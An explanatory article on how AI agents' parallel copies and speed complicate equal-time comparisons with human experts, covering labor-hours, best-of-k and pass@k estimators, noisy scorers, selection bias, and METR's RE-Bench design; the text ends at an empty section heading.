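# Parallel AI copies and serial human time in equal-time comparisons

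## What can be held equal when a person and an AI get the same time

An equal-time comparison gives people and an AI system the same task and time limit, then compares what each produces. Researchers use such comparisons to judge AI systems against professionals in programming, machine-learning research and other work that takes hours. A person does one thing after another until the time runs out, but an AI system's operator can run a thousand copies at once, each with the full time limit. Whether the AI got "the same time" as the person therefore depends on what one counts, such as elapsed time or the total time used by all copies.

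An AI agent is a language model plus the software around it (a "scaffold" or "harness") that lets the model open files, run programs and read the output. A run is one attempt at a task by one agent, from start to submission. A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers produced by training, so an extra copy needs more hardware but no further training.

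Human baselines, which measure how people perform on the same tasks, are slow to collect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which averaged about four and a half hours each. Kwa and most of the co-authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR now launches six independent AI runs per task, roughly 1,000 in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, all the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but restarts and checking extend this to at least a week or two.

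Adding more runs is easy, but speeding up a single run is hard. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a run cannot skip ahead. But the hardware can process many separate requests during the same step, as the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains.

### Elapsed time, labor-hours and compute

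Elapsed time is the time from start to finish, however many workers are active. A usable definition must specify when the clock starts and stops. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, is unusually explicit about this. It sets budgets of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, which cover everything from the start of the run to the final submission, including reading the task, training models and trying improvements. Scoring happens afterwards and does not count. A run that exceeds the limit by more than a small grace window is a timeout, even if the agent has left a submission file.

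Labor-hours are the total hours worked by all workers, usually called agent-hours when the workers are AI copies. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this measure when they treat one agent working for 12 hours as equal in cost to two agents working for 6 hours each. In their main experiments, up to 100 agents each work on a task for 12 hours, for a total of up to 1,200 agent-hours in 12 hours of clock time.

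Compute is the amount of calculation the hardware performs, and money is what somebody pays for it, which can be compared directly with a person's wages. When the models differ, equal agent-hours don't guarantee equal compute or equal spending. Wang and colleagues say ten agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, cost about as much as one or two running the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol. An experimenter who gave those two models equal agent-hours would therefore spend several times as much on GPT-5.6-sol.

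When one of these quantities is held equal, the others can still differ widely. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to work out hidden physical laws, compared a "Council" of five agents with a single agent, using the same model, the same tools and twenty minutes per run. The Council reached depth 3 on the study's ladder of force laws and the single agent depth 1, in all eight pairs of runs. But the Council called the model between 92 and 169 times in each run, while the single agent made only 10 to 14 calls. Counting agent-hours would not have closed that gap, because the Council still made between 18 and 34 calls per agent. *LLM-IDEA* acknowledges that it equalized only clock time. Its result is good evidence that the Council gets further in twenty minutes, but weak evidence about why, since the extra calls could account for some or all of the lead.

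### Eight hours, counted

If a person works on a task for eight hours, an experimenter can give an AI agent "the same eight hours" in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Elapsed hours | Labor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 8 hours | 8 | 8 |
| One 8-hour AI run | 8 | 8 |
| Sixteen half-hour AI runs, one after another | 8 | 8 |
| The same sixteen half-hour runs, all at once | 0.5 | 8 |
| Sixteen 8-hour AI runs, all at once | 8 | 128 |

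If the sixteen half-hour runs are independent, so that no run sees another's work, their scores don't depend on whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. Running them in parallel only shortens the wait, from eight hours to thirty minutes. An experimenter can therefore ignore the distinction when reporting only scores, but not when reporting speed.

The single 8-hour run and the sixteen short runs in sequence have identical entries in both columns, but they are different kinds of work. In the long run, an agent can use in the seventh hour what it found out in the second. Each short run starts from nothing and must fit all its sequential steps into half an hour. However, the short runs yield sixteen results, and the experimenter can keep the best one, which by itself raises the expected score. A person who makes one attempt doesn't have this advantage. A reader therefore needs to know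 the length of each run, the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them, as well as the two totals.

The last row takes the same clock time as the person but sixteen times the labor. Matching its labor-hours would take sixteen people one working day or one person sixteen working days, and there is no reason to expect those two arrangements to produce the same thing either. A thousand copies working for one eight-hour day would total 8,000 agent-hours, or about four years of one person's work at the 167 working hours per month that Kwa and colleagues use. If all copies run the same model at the same speed, compute is roughly proportional to labor-hours, so the last row also uses about sixteen times as much compute as the rows above.

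### What an hour of AI work contains

The table treats an hour of AI work as a fixed unit, but how much an AI does in an hour depends on how fast the provider generates text, how long the agent waits for other programs, and whether it keeps working.

Generation speed varies between models, and for a single model it varies with what the customer pays. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists 69 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.1 and 54 for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. An agent generating text continuously for eight hours would produce about 2.0 million tokens at the higher rate and 1.6 million at the lower. Speeds differ much more between service tiers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than standard, at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 21.6 million tokens in eight hours. *How NVIDIA GPUs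 Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives a factor of up to 8 for the later GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, supported on Claude Fable 5.2 among other models, offers up to 2.5 times the standard output speed at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities".

These are vendors' maximum figures, and customers will often get lower speeds. Even so, the figures are large enough to distort an equal-time comparison. In 8 hours, an agent running at 14 times the standard speed generates as much text as a standard-speed agent does in 112 hours, which is close to the 128 agent-hours in the last row of the table. Yet the faster agent counts as one copy with 8 agent-hours, and all of its text can form a single chain in which later steps build on earlier ones.

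Speed can also change without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a more consistent speed than standard processing "even during peak demand", which implies that standard processing is less steady when demand is high. Two runs with identical settings could therefore do different amounts of work in an hour because one started at a busy time of day.

Faster text generation does not shorten the time an agent spends waiting. Harris describes the usual loop, in which an agent writes code, runs a tool on it, reads the result and chooses its next step. Suppose an 8-hour run consists of four hours of generating text and four hours of waiting for a machine-learning model to train. A 14-fold increase in generation speed cuts the text generation to about 17 minutes but does not speed up the training, so the run still takes nearly 4 hours 20 minutes, more than half the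 original time. OpenAI expects its own researchers, who often launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, to fit several such rounds into a workday with Ultrafast. This is a company's forecast about its own product, and it can come true only where text generation, rather than the experiments themselves, took up most of the night.

In some tasks, running experiments takes up much of the allotted time. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gives agents one graphics card and seven machine-learning research problems, each with a limit on elapsed time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started an average of 5 training scripts per run on one problem and 17 on two others. When a run has time for five experiments, an agent that writes its code in half the time may still complete only five or six.

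This is a reason to be careful with published speed figures. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* reports time per task, and the quickest model listed is GPT-6 Luna at low effort, at 0.6 minutes. The firm calculates this figure by dividing the number of tokens a model outputs by its output speed. That is a sensible measure of the model's own working time, but it leaves out the time a test suite or training job takes to run, which a comparison with a person on the clock has to include.

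Agents also stop before their time is up. On a time-series forecasting problem in *1GC-7RC*, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 used an average of 38% of its available time. Stopping early can be reasonable when the result is already good, but it can also be a failure. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two older models and attributed 16 of o1's 32 failures and 8 of GPT-4's 31 to giving up too soon. Those models are long out of date and the samples are small, so the proportions are weak evidence about current agents. Still, a time budget sets only the maximum time an agent can work, and an agent given eight hours may have worked for three.

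Counting the hours an agent used doesn't correct for this, because those hours are a poor guide to useful work. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image-analysis tasks from biology, ranked runs of the same task by duration and found essentially no relation between duration and score. Across all tasks, runs that scored below 0.1 out of 1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), where nine agents worked on open research problems drawn from 15 papers, the agent with the longest median run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 19.5 hours, recorded the fewest steps and had one of the lowest pass rates. Part of the difference in steps comes from harnesses counting them differently. The agents also differ in more than run time, which may affect their pass rates.

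Neither study assigned running times at random. Agents submit and stop once they have solved the problem but keep trying while they are stuck, so long runs can fail more often even if extra time would help any given run. An experimenter has to vary the time budget itself to measure the effect of additional hours.

### Time horizon measures something else

METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, measures task difficulty by the hours a task takes a human. Readers often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work on its own.

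Kwa and colleagues compute an agent's 50% time horizon in three steps. They time people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, t. They have the agent attempt each task several times and record how often it succeeds. Then they fit the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), which does not include the time the agent took. Here p is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

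In January 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The central estimate means the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person, new to the project, nearly five hours. It doesn't show how long the model itself takes, which could be ten minutes or ten hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, but it does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up.

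An eight-hour horizon and an eight-hour budget are therefore different quantities. The horizon does relate to copying, however, because METR counts a task as long only if it can't be divided among many workers. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or AI calls could share them. Debugging a complex system is METR's example of a long task, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR (2026) accordingly describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

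## How taking the best of many runs raises a score

An experimenter with sixteen AI runs and one human attempt at the same task can report the average of the sixteen runs or only the best. Keeping only the highest-scoring of k runs is called best-of-k, and METR uses it to score agents on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research tasks. How much this raises the AI's result depends on the number of runs, how much they differ, and whether anyone can tell which one is best.

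### Tasks marked pass or fail

Suppose each run passes a task with probability p, independently of the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single run passes with probability p = 0.1, the best of four passes 34% of the time, the best of eight 57% and the best of sixteen 81%. The sixteenth run adds only about 2 percentage points, because it matters only when the first fifteen have all failed. A person who passes this task on half of their attempts has a higher pass rate with one attempt than the best of six runs (47%), but a lower one than the best of seven (52%).

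In practice p is unknown, and experimenters estimate pass@k from n runs, of which c passed. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, showed that this gives the wrong answer on average. The answer comes out too low, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Their alternative counts subsets. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures, so the estimate is

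pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If 2 of 20 runs passed, this puts pass@5 at 45%, while the obvious method gives 41%.

An unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. METR's six runs per task can therefore support an estimate of pass@6 but not of pass@16, and any figure for a thousand copies would rest on extra assumptions about how p varies. The runs must also be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators for using the number of test cases in a single submission as n, which measures something else.

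### Graded scores, and why spread matters

For tasks with graded scores, the matching quantity is score@k, the expected highest score among k runs. The same counting works. Sort the n scores from lowest, x(1), to highest, x(n). The score x(i) is the highest in a subset of size k when the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. This gives

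score@k ≈ Σ from i = k to n of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] · x(i),

a formula that Walder and Karkhanis and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) both derive.

If six runs score 20, 30, 35, 40, 55 and 90, their average is 45. For k = 3, the scores 35, 40, 55 and 90 get weights of 1/20, 3/20, 6/20 and 10/20, so score@3 is about 69. Half the weight falls on the best run, and if that run had scored 60 instead of 90, score@3 would have been about 54. The estimator is right on average, but with only a few runs it can depend heavily on one lucky run.

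If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then score@k = μ + σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for k = 4 and 1.77 for k = 16. For k = 1,000, κ is about 3.24. Going from one run to sixteen therefore raises the score more than going from sixteen to a thousand.

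The mean enters this formula once, however many runs there are, while κ multiplies the spread. An agent with a lower average can therefore come out ahead when k is large:

| Runs | Agent A (mean 50, standard deviation 5) | Agent B (mean 45, standard deviation 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 77.4 |

Real scores usually have a ceiling, so the bottom row is probably exaggerated, but developers do face this trade-off. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, and found that 0.2 was best for a single sample from one of their models and 0.8 was best for 100 samples. Walder and Karkhanis found the same trade-off when they trained the model Gemma2-9B on mathematics problems in two ways. The version trained for single attempts scored 22.2% with one try and 42.6% with sixteen,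 while the version trained for the best of eight scored 20.7% and 48.4%.

This makes comparisons with people harder to interpret. A person who gets one attempt has a reason to play safe that an agent lacks when its operator will keep only the best of sixteen runs. People might also take more risks if they knew that only the best of several attempts would count.

### Copies fail on the same tasks

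The formula for pass@k holds for one task with one value of p. Applying it to a benchmark's average pass rate can greatly overstate the score. Suppose p is 0.2 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.1, as before, but the best of sixteen runs now passes 49% of tasks instead of 81%, and no number of runs passes more than half. Copies of one model share the same weights, so adding copies doesn't help on tasks that a single copy can never pass. The right procedure is to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

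Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the error from assuming that all problems are equally hard, using 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved them 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

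Variation in difficulty also explains why gains across a whole benchmark are so slow. Early runs solve most of the easy tasks, leaving mainly hard ones for later runs. On a single task with p = 0.1, every seven more runs roughly halve the chance of failure. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the share still unsolved after k runs is 1/(k + 1), so each halving takes about twice as many total runs as the last.

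*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which is now mostly of historical interest. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 independent attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. The increase is far smaller than the simple formula would predict. With p = 0.159 on every issue, five attempts would have solved 58%, but in the paper's cost comparison they solved 29.6%.

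Later models show the same pattern on harder material. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems whose hardest level, Tier 4, has 48 problems in Epoch's evaluations. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight between them. If every problem had been equally hard, the two runs would have solved about eleven between them. (One run used the web app and the other Epoch's own scaffold, so they were not perfect repeats.)

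Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* drew ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model 100 more times on each, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. GPT-5 solved none of them. This is decent evidence of real blind spots, but zero passes in 132 attempts at any one problem is still compatible with a pass rate p of around 2%, and at that rate a thousand copies would almost certainly solve the problem at least once.

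A better model can solve problems that many runs of weaker models have not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all earlier runs of all models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems, and that one run of GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, including four that no earlier run had solved. Taking the best of many runs can also match a stronger system. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the best of ten runs of GPT-5.4 reached 38% on Tier 4, the same as a single run of GPT-5.4 Pro.

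Mixing different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlated at 0.80 on MATH. Mixing the two would have added 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, 26 issues were not resolved by any of 175 systems that developers submitted.

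### Finding the best run

Pass@k and score@k both describe the best run in a set, but someone still has to identify that run. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for separately measuring how often a correct run exists, how often the scorer picks a correct run when one exists, and how often the returned answer is right. The third rate is the product of the other two. Many published results include only the first of these rates.

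For graded scores, *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a study of robots choosing among candidate actions, has a useful way to split the gain:

gain over a random pick = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

Candidate opportunity is the true quality of the best candidate minus the average. Selection loss is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the one chosen. Suppose the six scores above are the runs' true qualities. The opportunity is then 90 − 45 = 45 points. A perfectly reliable scorer picks the 90-point run and gains all 45. A scorer that picks the 55-point run loses 35 of those points and gains 10. Picking at random loses all 45 on average, so the average gain is zero however many runs there are.

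*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly the gain disappears as the scorer gets worse. The experiment sampled 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and chose among them in several ways:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 77.2% |
| Scorer with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no scorer | 45.5% |
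| Scorer with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Scorer that checks only the format | 21.3% |
| Scorer with 50% of its verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| One answer, no choice | 20.9% |

A 10% error rate sounds harmless, but it removed more than 40% of the gain. The reason is that wrong answers often outnumber right ones, so even a small share of them can crowd out the right ones. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the case where the experimenter submits a random run from among those the scorer accepts. Let τ be the chance that the scorer accepts a correct run and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

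success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

Here s is the share of runs that the scorer accepts, and a is the share that are both accepted and correct. With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the scorer accepts 18% of runs, and half of those are wrong. The best of sixteen runs then succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 81% under a perfect scorer. More runs barely help, because the success rate cannot exceed a/s, which is 50%.

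Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that if a strong model's single-run accuracy exceeds a weak model's accuracy among runs that pass the tests, the weak model can't catch up with any number of runs. They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program that passes the tests does damage. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted up to 8 for each wrong one that passed. Even though they subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

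A scorer's error rate also depends on which model's output it scores. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval, the programming benchmark from the Codex paper, using programs and test results released by Stroebl and colleagues. The benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Experimenters therefore have to recheck a test suite for each new model.

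Extra runs can even lower the result. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the average scores of the two groups decide the contest, and with many candidates the spreads do. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

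n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)],

where c marks correct answers and w wrong ones. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. This is an approximation, and it doesn't give the exact best number of runs.

Formal proofs are the easiest to score, because a proof checker can reliably reject every wrong candidate. Ordinary answers are much harder to score. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests chose among 100. Choosing the sample in which the model had the most confidence solved 44.5%. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the share solved by the best of three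 selection methods rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

More recent results are mixed. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, had Llama 3.1 70B vote over several of its own answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 64.3% with one answer to 68.7% with ten, then levelled off. Iyengar found that the benefit of asking more AI judges depended on the questions. On a science benchmark with 64 candidates, taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one added 4.8 points. On MATH-500 it added essentially nothing, because the judges also shared blind spots, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight available.

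Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the sample. If a benchmark's hidden tests pick the best of sixteen runs, the AI side has received information that a person with one submission never had. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly says that evaluators should label a result "oracle-assisted" if the agent retries only because the evaluator knows its first answer was wrong (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). The objection does not apply when the task provides a score that both sides can check as often as they like, such as a program's running time.

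### Why the winner's score is too high

Besides sometimes picking the wrong run, a noisy scorer gives the run it picks too high a score on average, because most winning runs win partly by being good and partly by getting a lucky measurement.

Suppose the true quality of an agent's runs averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the scorer adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 5. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.07. The highest of sixteen measured scores averages 50 + 1.77 × 7.07 = 62.5. Half of the variance in measured scores is error, so half of the winner's 12.5-point lead is luck, and its true quality averages only 56.2. (The truly best of the sixteen averages 58.8, but this scorer often misses it.)

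Now suppose a person makes one attempt with a true quality of 58. The same scorer gives that attempt 58 on average, since nobody selected it for its score. The person loses the comparison on score, 58 to 62.5, even though the person's work has the higher true quality, 58 to 56.2.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contains a proof that the highest of two or more independent, noisy estimates of the same ability exceeds the true value on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. This bias also affects human scores if an experimenter reports the best of several attempts.

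The remedy is to choose the winner and then score it again using new test items or a new measurement that played no part in the choice. In the example, the second score would average 56.2. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* re-scores this way in one of its reference measurements, using two repeats of each action to make the choice and a third to measure the result. Re-scoring the top three and again keeping the highest would bring back part of the bias.

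Picking the best result can raise a score even when the pool is small. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) improved an agent's harness by repeatedly keeping the better of two candidates. Three winners scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were picked, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they were measured again. When the best result is picked from about 150 methods, as in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, there are far more chances for a lucky score.

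Hu and Tang measured larger gaps. They let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The process reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds, so one round of best-of-k would normally inflate the score less.

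In a test of the remedy, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the improvements, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The bias can change conclusions as well as numbers. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching for better prompts had improved eleven models' performance on a set of mathematics questions, at four budgets. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to select it overstated performance by 3.1 points on average and gave the right direction of change in only 21 of 44 cases. Repeatedly splitting the questions, then choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, gave the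 right direction in 42. The reference values were based on this second method's way of choosing prompts, which gives it an advantage, but 21 of 44 is poor regardless.

### The hours spent checking

Without an automatic scorer, people have to check the attempts, and their time should count toward the AI side's labor-hours. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking one attempt takes half an hour. Checking sixteen attempts then takes eight hours, as long as doing the task. Checking a thousand takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

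For pass-or-fail tasks, the checker can stop at the first success. With p = 0.1 and sixteen runs, the checker reads about eight candidates on average, which takes four hours, and has an 81% chance of finding a good one. Screening the candidates automatically first saves more time. The scorer with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would pass on about three of the sixteen, which take under an hour and a half to read. If the checker always recognises a correct attempt, the chance of ending up with one is still 78%. A mediocre scorer can therefore be very good at reducing the number of candidates to read, even if it is nearly useless for making the final choice.

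Graded tasks have no such stopping point, because the next candidate might always be better. Researchers who collect large samples of answers read only a few of them. Brown and colleagues had one model produce 10,000 answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, and checked the reasoning in 105 of the correct answers by hand. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of those, and they also found a problem whose official answer was wrong.

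AI judges cost less than people, but they still use computation. Iyengar counted each judgement as using as much computation as generating an answer, and compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between the two. Always using nine judgements per answer scored 1.7 points lower than the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on the science benchmark. Always using one judgement scored 0.1 and 2.6 points lower, respectively.

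Checking the results also adds to the elapsed time. Sixteen half-hour runs in parallel finish in thirty minutes, but if one person then spends half an hour reading each result, the chosen one is ready after eight and a half hours. A person who started at the same time and took eight hours to do the task would have finished half an hour earlier.

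## One long run or many short ones within a fixed number of hours

An experimenter who gives an AI agent eight labor-hours has to decide how to divide them. One run can take all eight hours, or sixteen runs can take half an hour each, with only the best one counting. In general, T labor-hours allow k runs of t hours each, where T = k × t. With T fixed, adding runs makes each one shorter, so more runs help only if the gain from choosing among them outweighs the loss from shortening each one.

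### When splitting the hours helps

In one special case, it makes no difference how the hours are divided. Suppose a task is marked pass or fail, and an agent that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute however long it has been working. A run of t hours then fails with probability e^(−rt), where r is the rate at which successes arrive. All k runs fail with probability (e^(−rt))^k = e^(−rT), which depends on the total hours T but not on the length of each run.

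Splitting helps when the chance of success falls during a run. An agent may use up its good ideas early, or commit to a bad one and keep repairing it, and then a fresh start is more likely to succeed than another hour of the same run. Splitting also helps when success depends on luck in the opening choices, because many short runs give the agent many chances to begin well. If an agent passes 10% of its half-hour runs, at least one of sixteen independent runs will pass 81% of the time, so a single eight-hour run is better only if it passes more often than that.

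Splitting the hours into short runs hurts when later steps build on earlier ones. If a task consists of six one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, no half-hour run can pass, however many there are. Preparation has a similar effect. A worker who needs two hours to understand a problem gets six productive hours from an eight-hour attempt and none from four two-hour attempts.

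With graded scores, the best run length can change with the budget. Suppose an agent's scores average 30 in half-hour runs, 45 in two-hour runs and 58 in eight-hour runs, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 at every length. The expected best scores are:

| Run length | 2 total hours | 8 total hours | 32 total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 45.4 | 56.5 | 65.2 |
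| 2 hours | 45.0 | 60.4 | 71.5 |
| 8 hours | not possible | 58.0 | 73.4 |

Half-hour runs are narrowly best with a total of two hours, two-hour runs with eight, and eight-hour runs with thirty-two. Each fourfold increase in the number of half-hour runs adds less than the one before (15, 11 and then 9 points), while longer runs keep raising the average. An experimenter who uses the same run length for every total will therefore understate what the agent could do with some of them.

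### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is still the best-known experiment to plot people and AI agents against the same total hours. Neev Parikh, who worked at METR, explained the design that December in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

The benchmark has seven machine-learning research tasks. In two, the goal is faster code. One involves speeding up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics card (GPU), and the other a script that fine-tunes a language model. In three, the goal is a lower loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. These tasks are predicting the best settings for a large model from experiments on small ones, building a language model without operations such as division, and repairing a model whose embedding layer (the part that turns tokens into numbers) METR had scrambled. In the last two, the goal is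 better answers from an existing model. One is training GPT-2 to answer questions, and the other is writing prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in Rust. The Rust task needs no GPU, and the most demanding tasks use up to six.

A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means matching a reference solution by the task's author, who had typically worked on it for several days. Scores can exceed 1.

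METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. According to notes on the paper *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts*, 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The experts came from METR's professional contacts, PhD programmes and job applicants, and METR tried to give each person a task that suited their experience. The experts could browse the internet and use chatbots. The AI agents, which used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, had the same machines and the same rules.

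METR's main graph covers time budgets of up to 64 hours, but nobody worked for that long. For budgets above eight hours, METR pooled separate attempts by different people. To estimate the human score at 16 hours, it drew two people's attempts at a task at random, kept the better score, repeated this many times and averaged the results. The score at 32 hours is in effect the best of four people's scores. For budgets below eight hours, METR used the scores that people had reached partway through. It scored the agents by best-of-k in the same way, using runs of half an hour, two hours or eight hours.

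METR reported that the best agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours in total. With eight hours, people scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

The AI agents led early largely because the people had barely begun. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that people spent most of the first two hours reading the code and the relevant research, while an agent would write a first solution within minutes. "Four times as high" is therefore a ratio to a very small human score. It is sound evidence that these agents got started faster, but not that they were four times as skilled.

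After the quick start, the agents tended to keep returning to the approach they had tried first. According to Parikh, sixteen fresh starts did much better than one eight-hour run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs, while the agent built on o1-preview, which used a different scaffold, did best with two-hour runs.

The 32-hour result compares four separate eight-hour attempts by people with 64 half-hour runs or 16 two-hour runs by an agent. People led because their individual attempts were much better, and the experiment did not test what one expert would do with 32 consecutive hours. Choosing among attempts also helped people. If every attempt had the same 24% chance of reaching the reference solution, at least one of four would reach it 67% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some tasks are harder than others, but much of the rise in human scores after eight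 hours must come from choosing among attempts.

According to Parikh, best-of-k should be used only if the worker can see the score and the task can be reset. RE-Bench mostly meets both conditions. In much other work, a failed attempt leaves damage behind or there is no score to check until long afterwards, so nobody could have delivered the best of sixteen attempts.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how to handle a task that breaks the first condition. It used five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access, and allowed the model 16 two-hour attempts at each, or 32 hours per task. Google DeepMind made 24 runs per task, repeatedly drew sets of 16 and took the highest score in each set. One task, predicting a large model's best settings, hides its score from the agent, so Google DeepMind used the average of the runs there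 instead of the maximum.

### How newer models score

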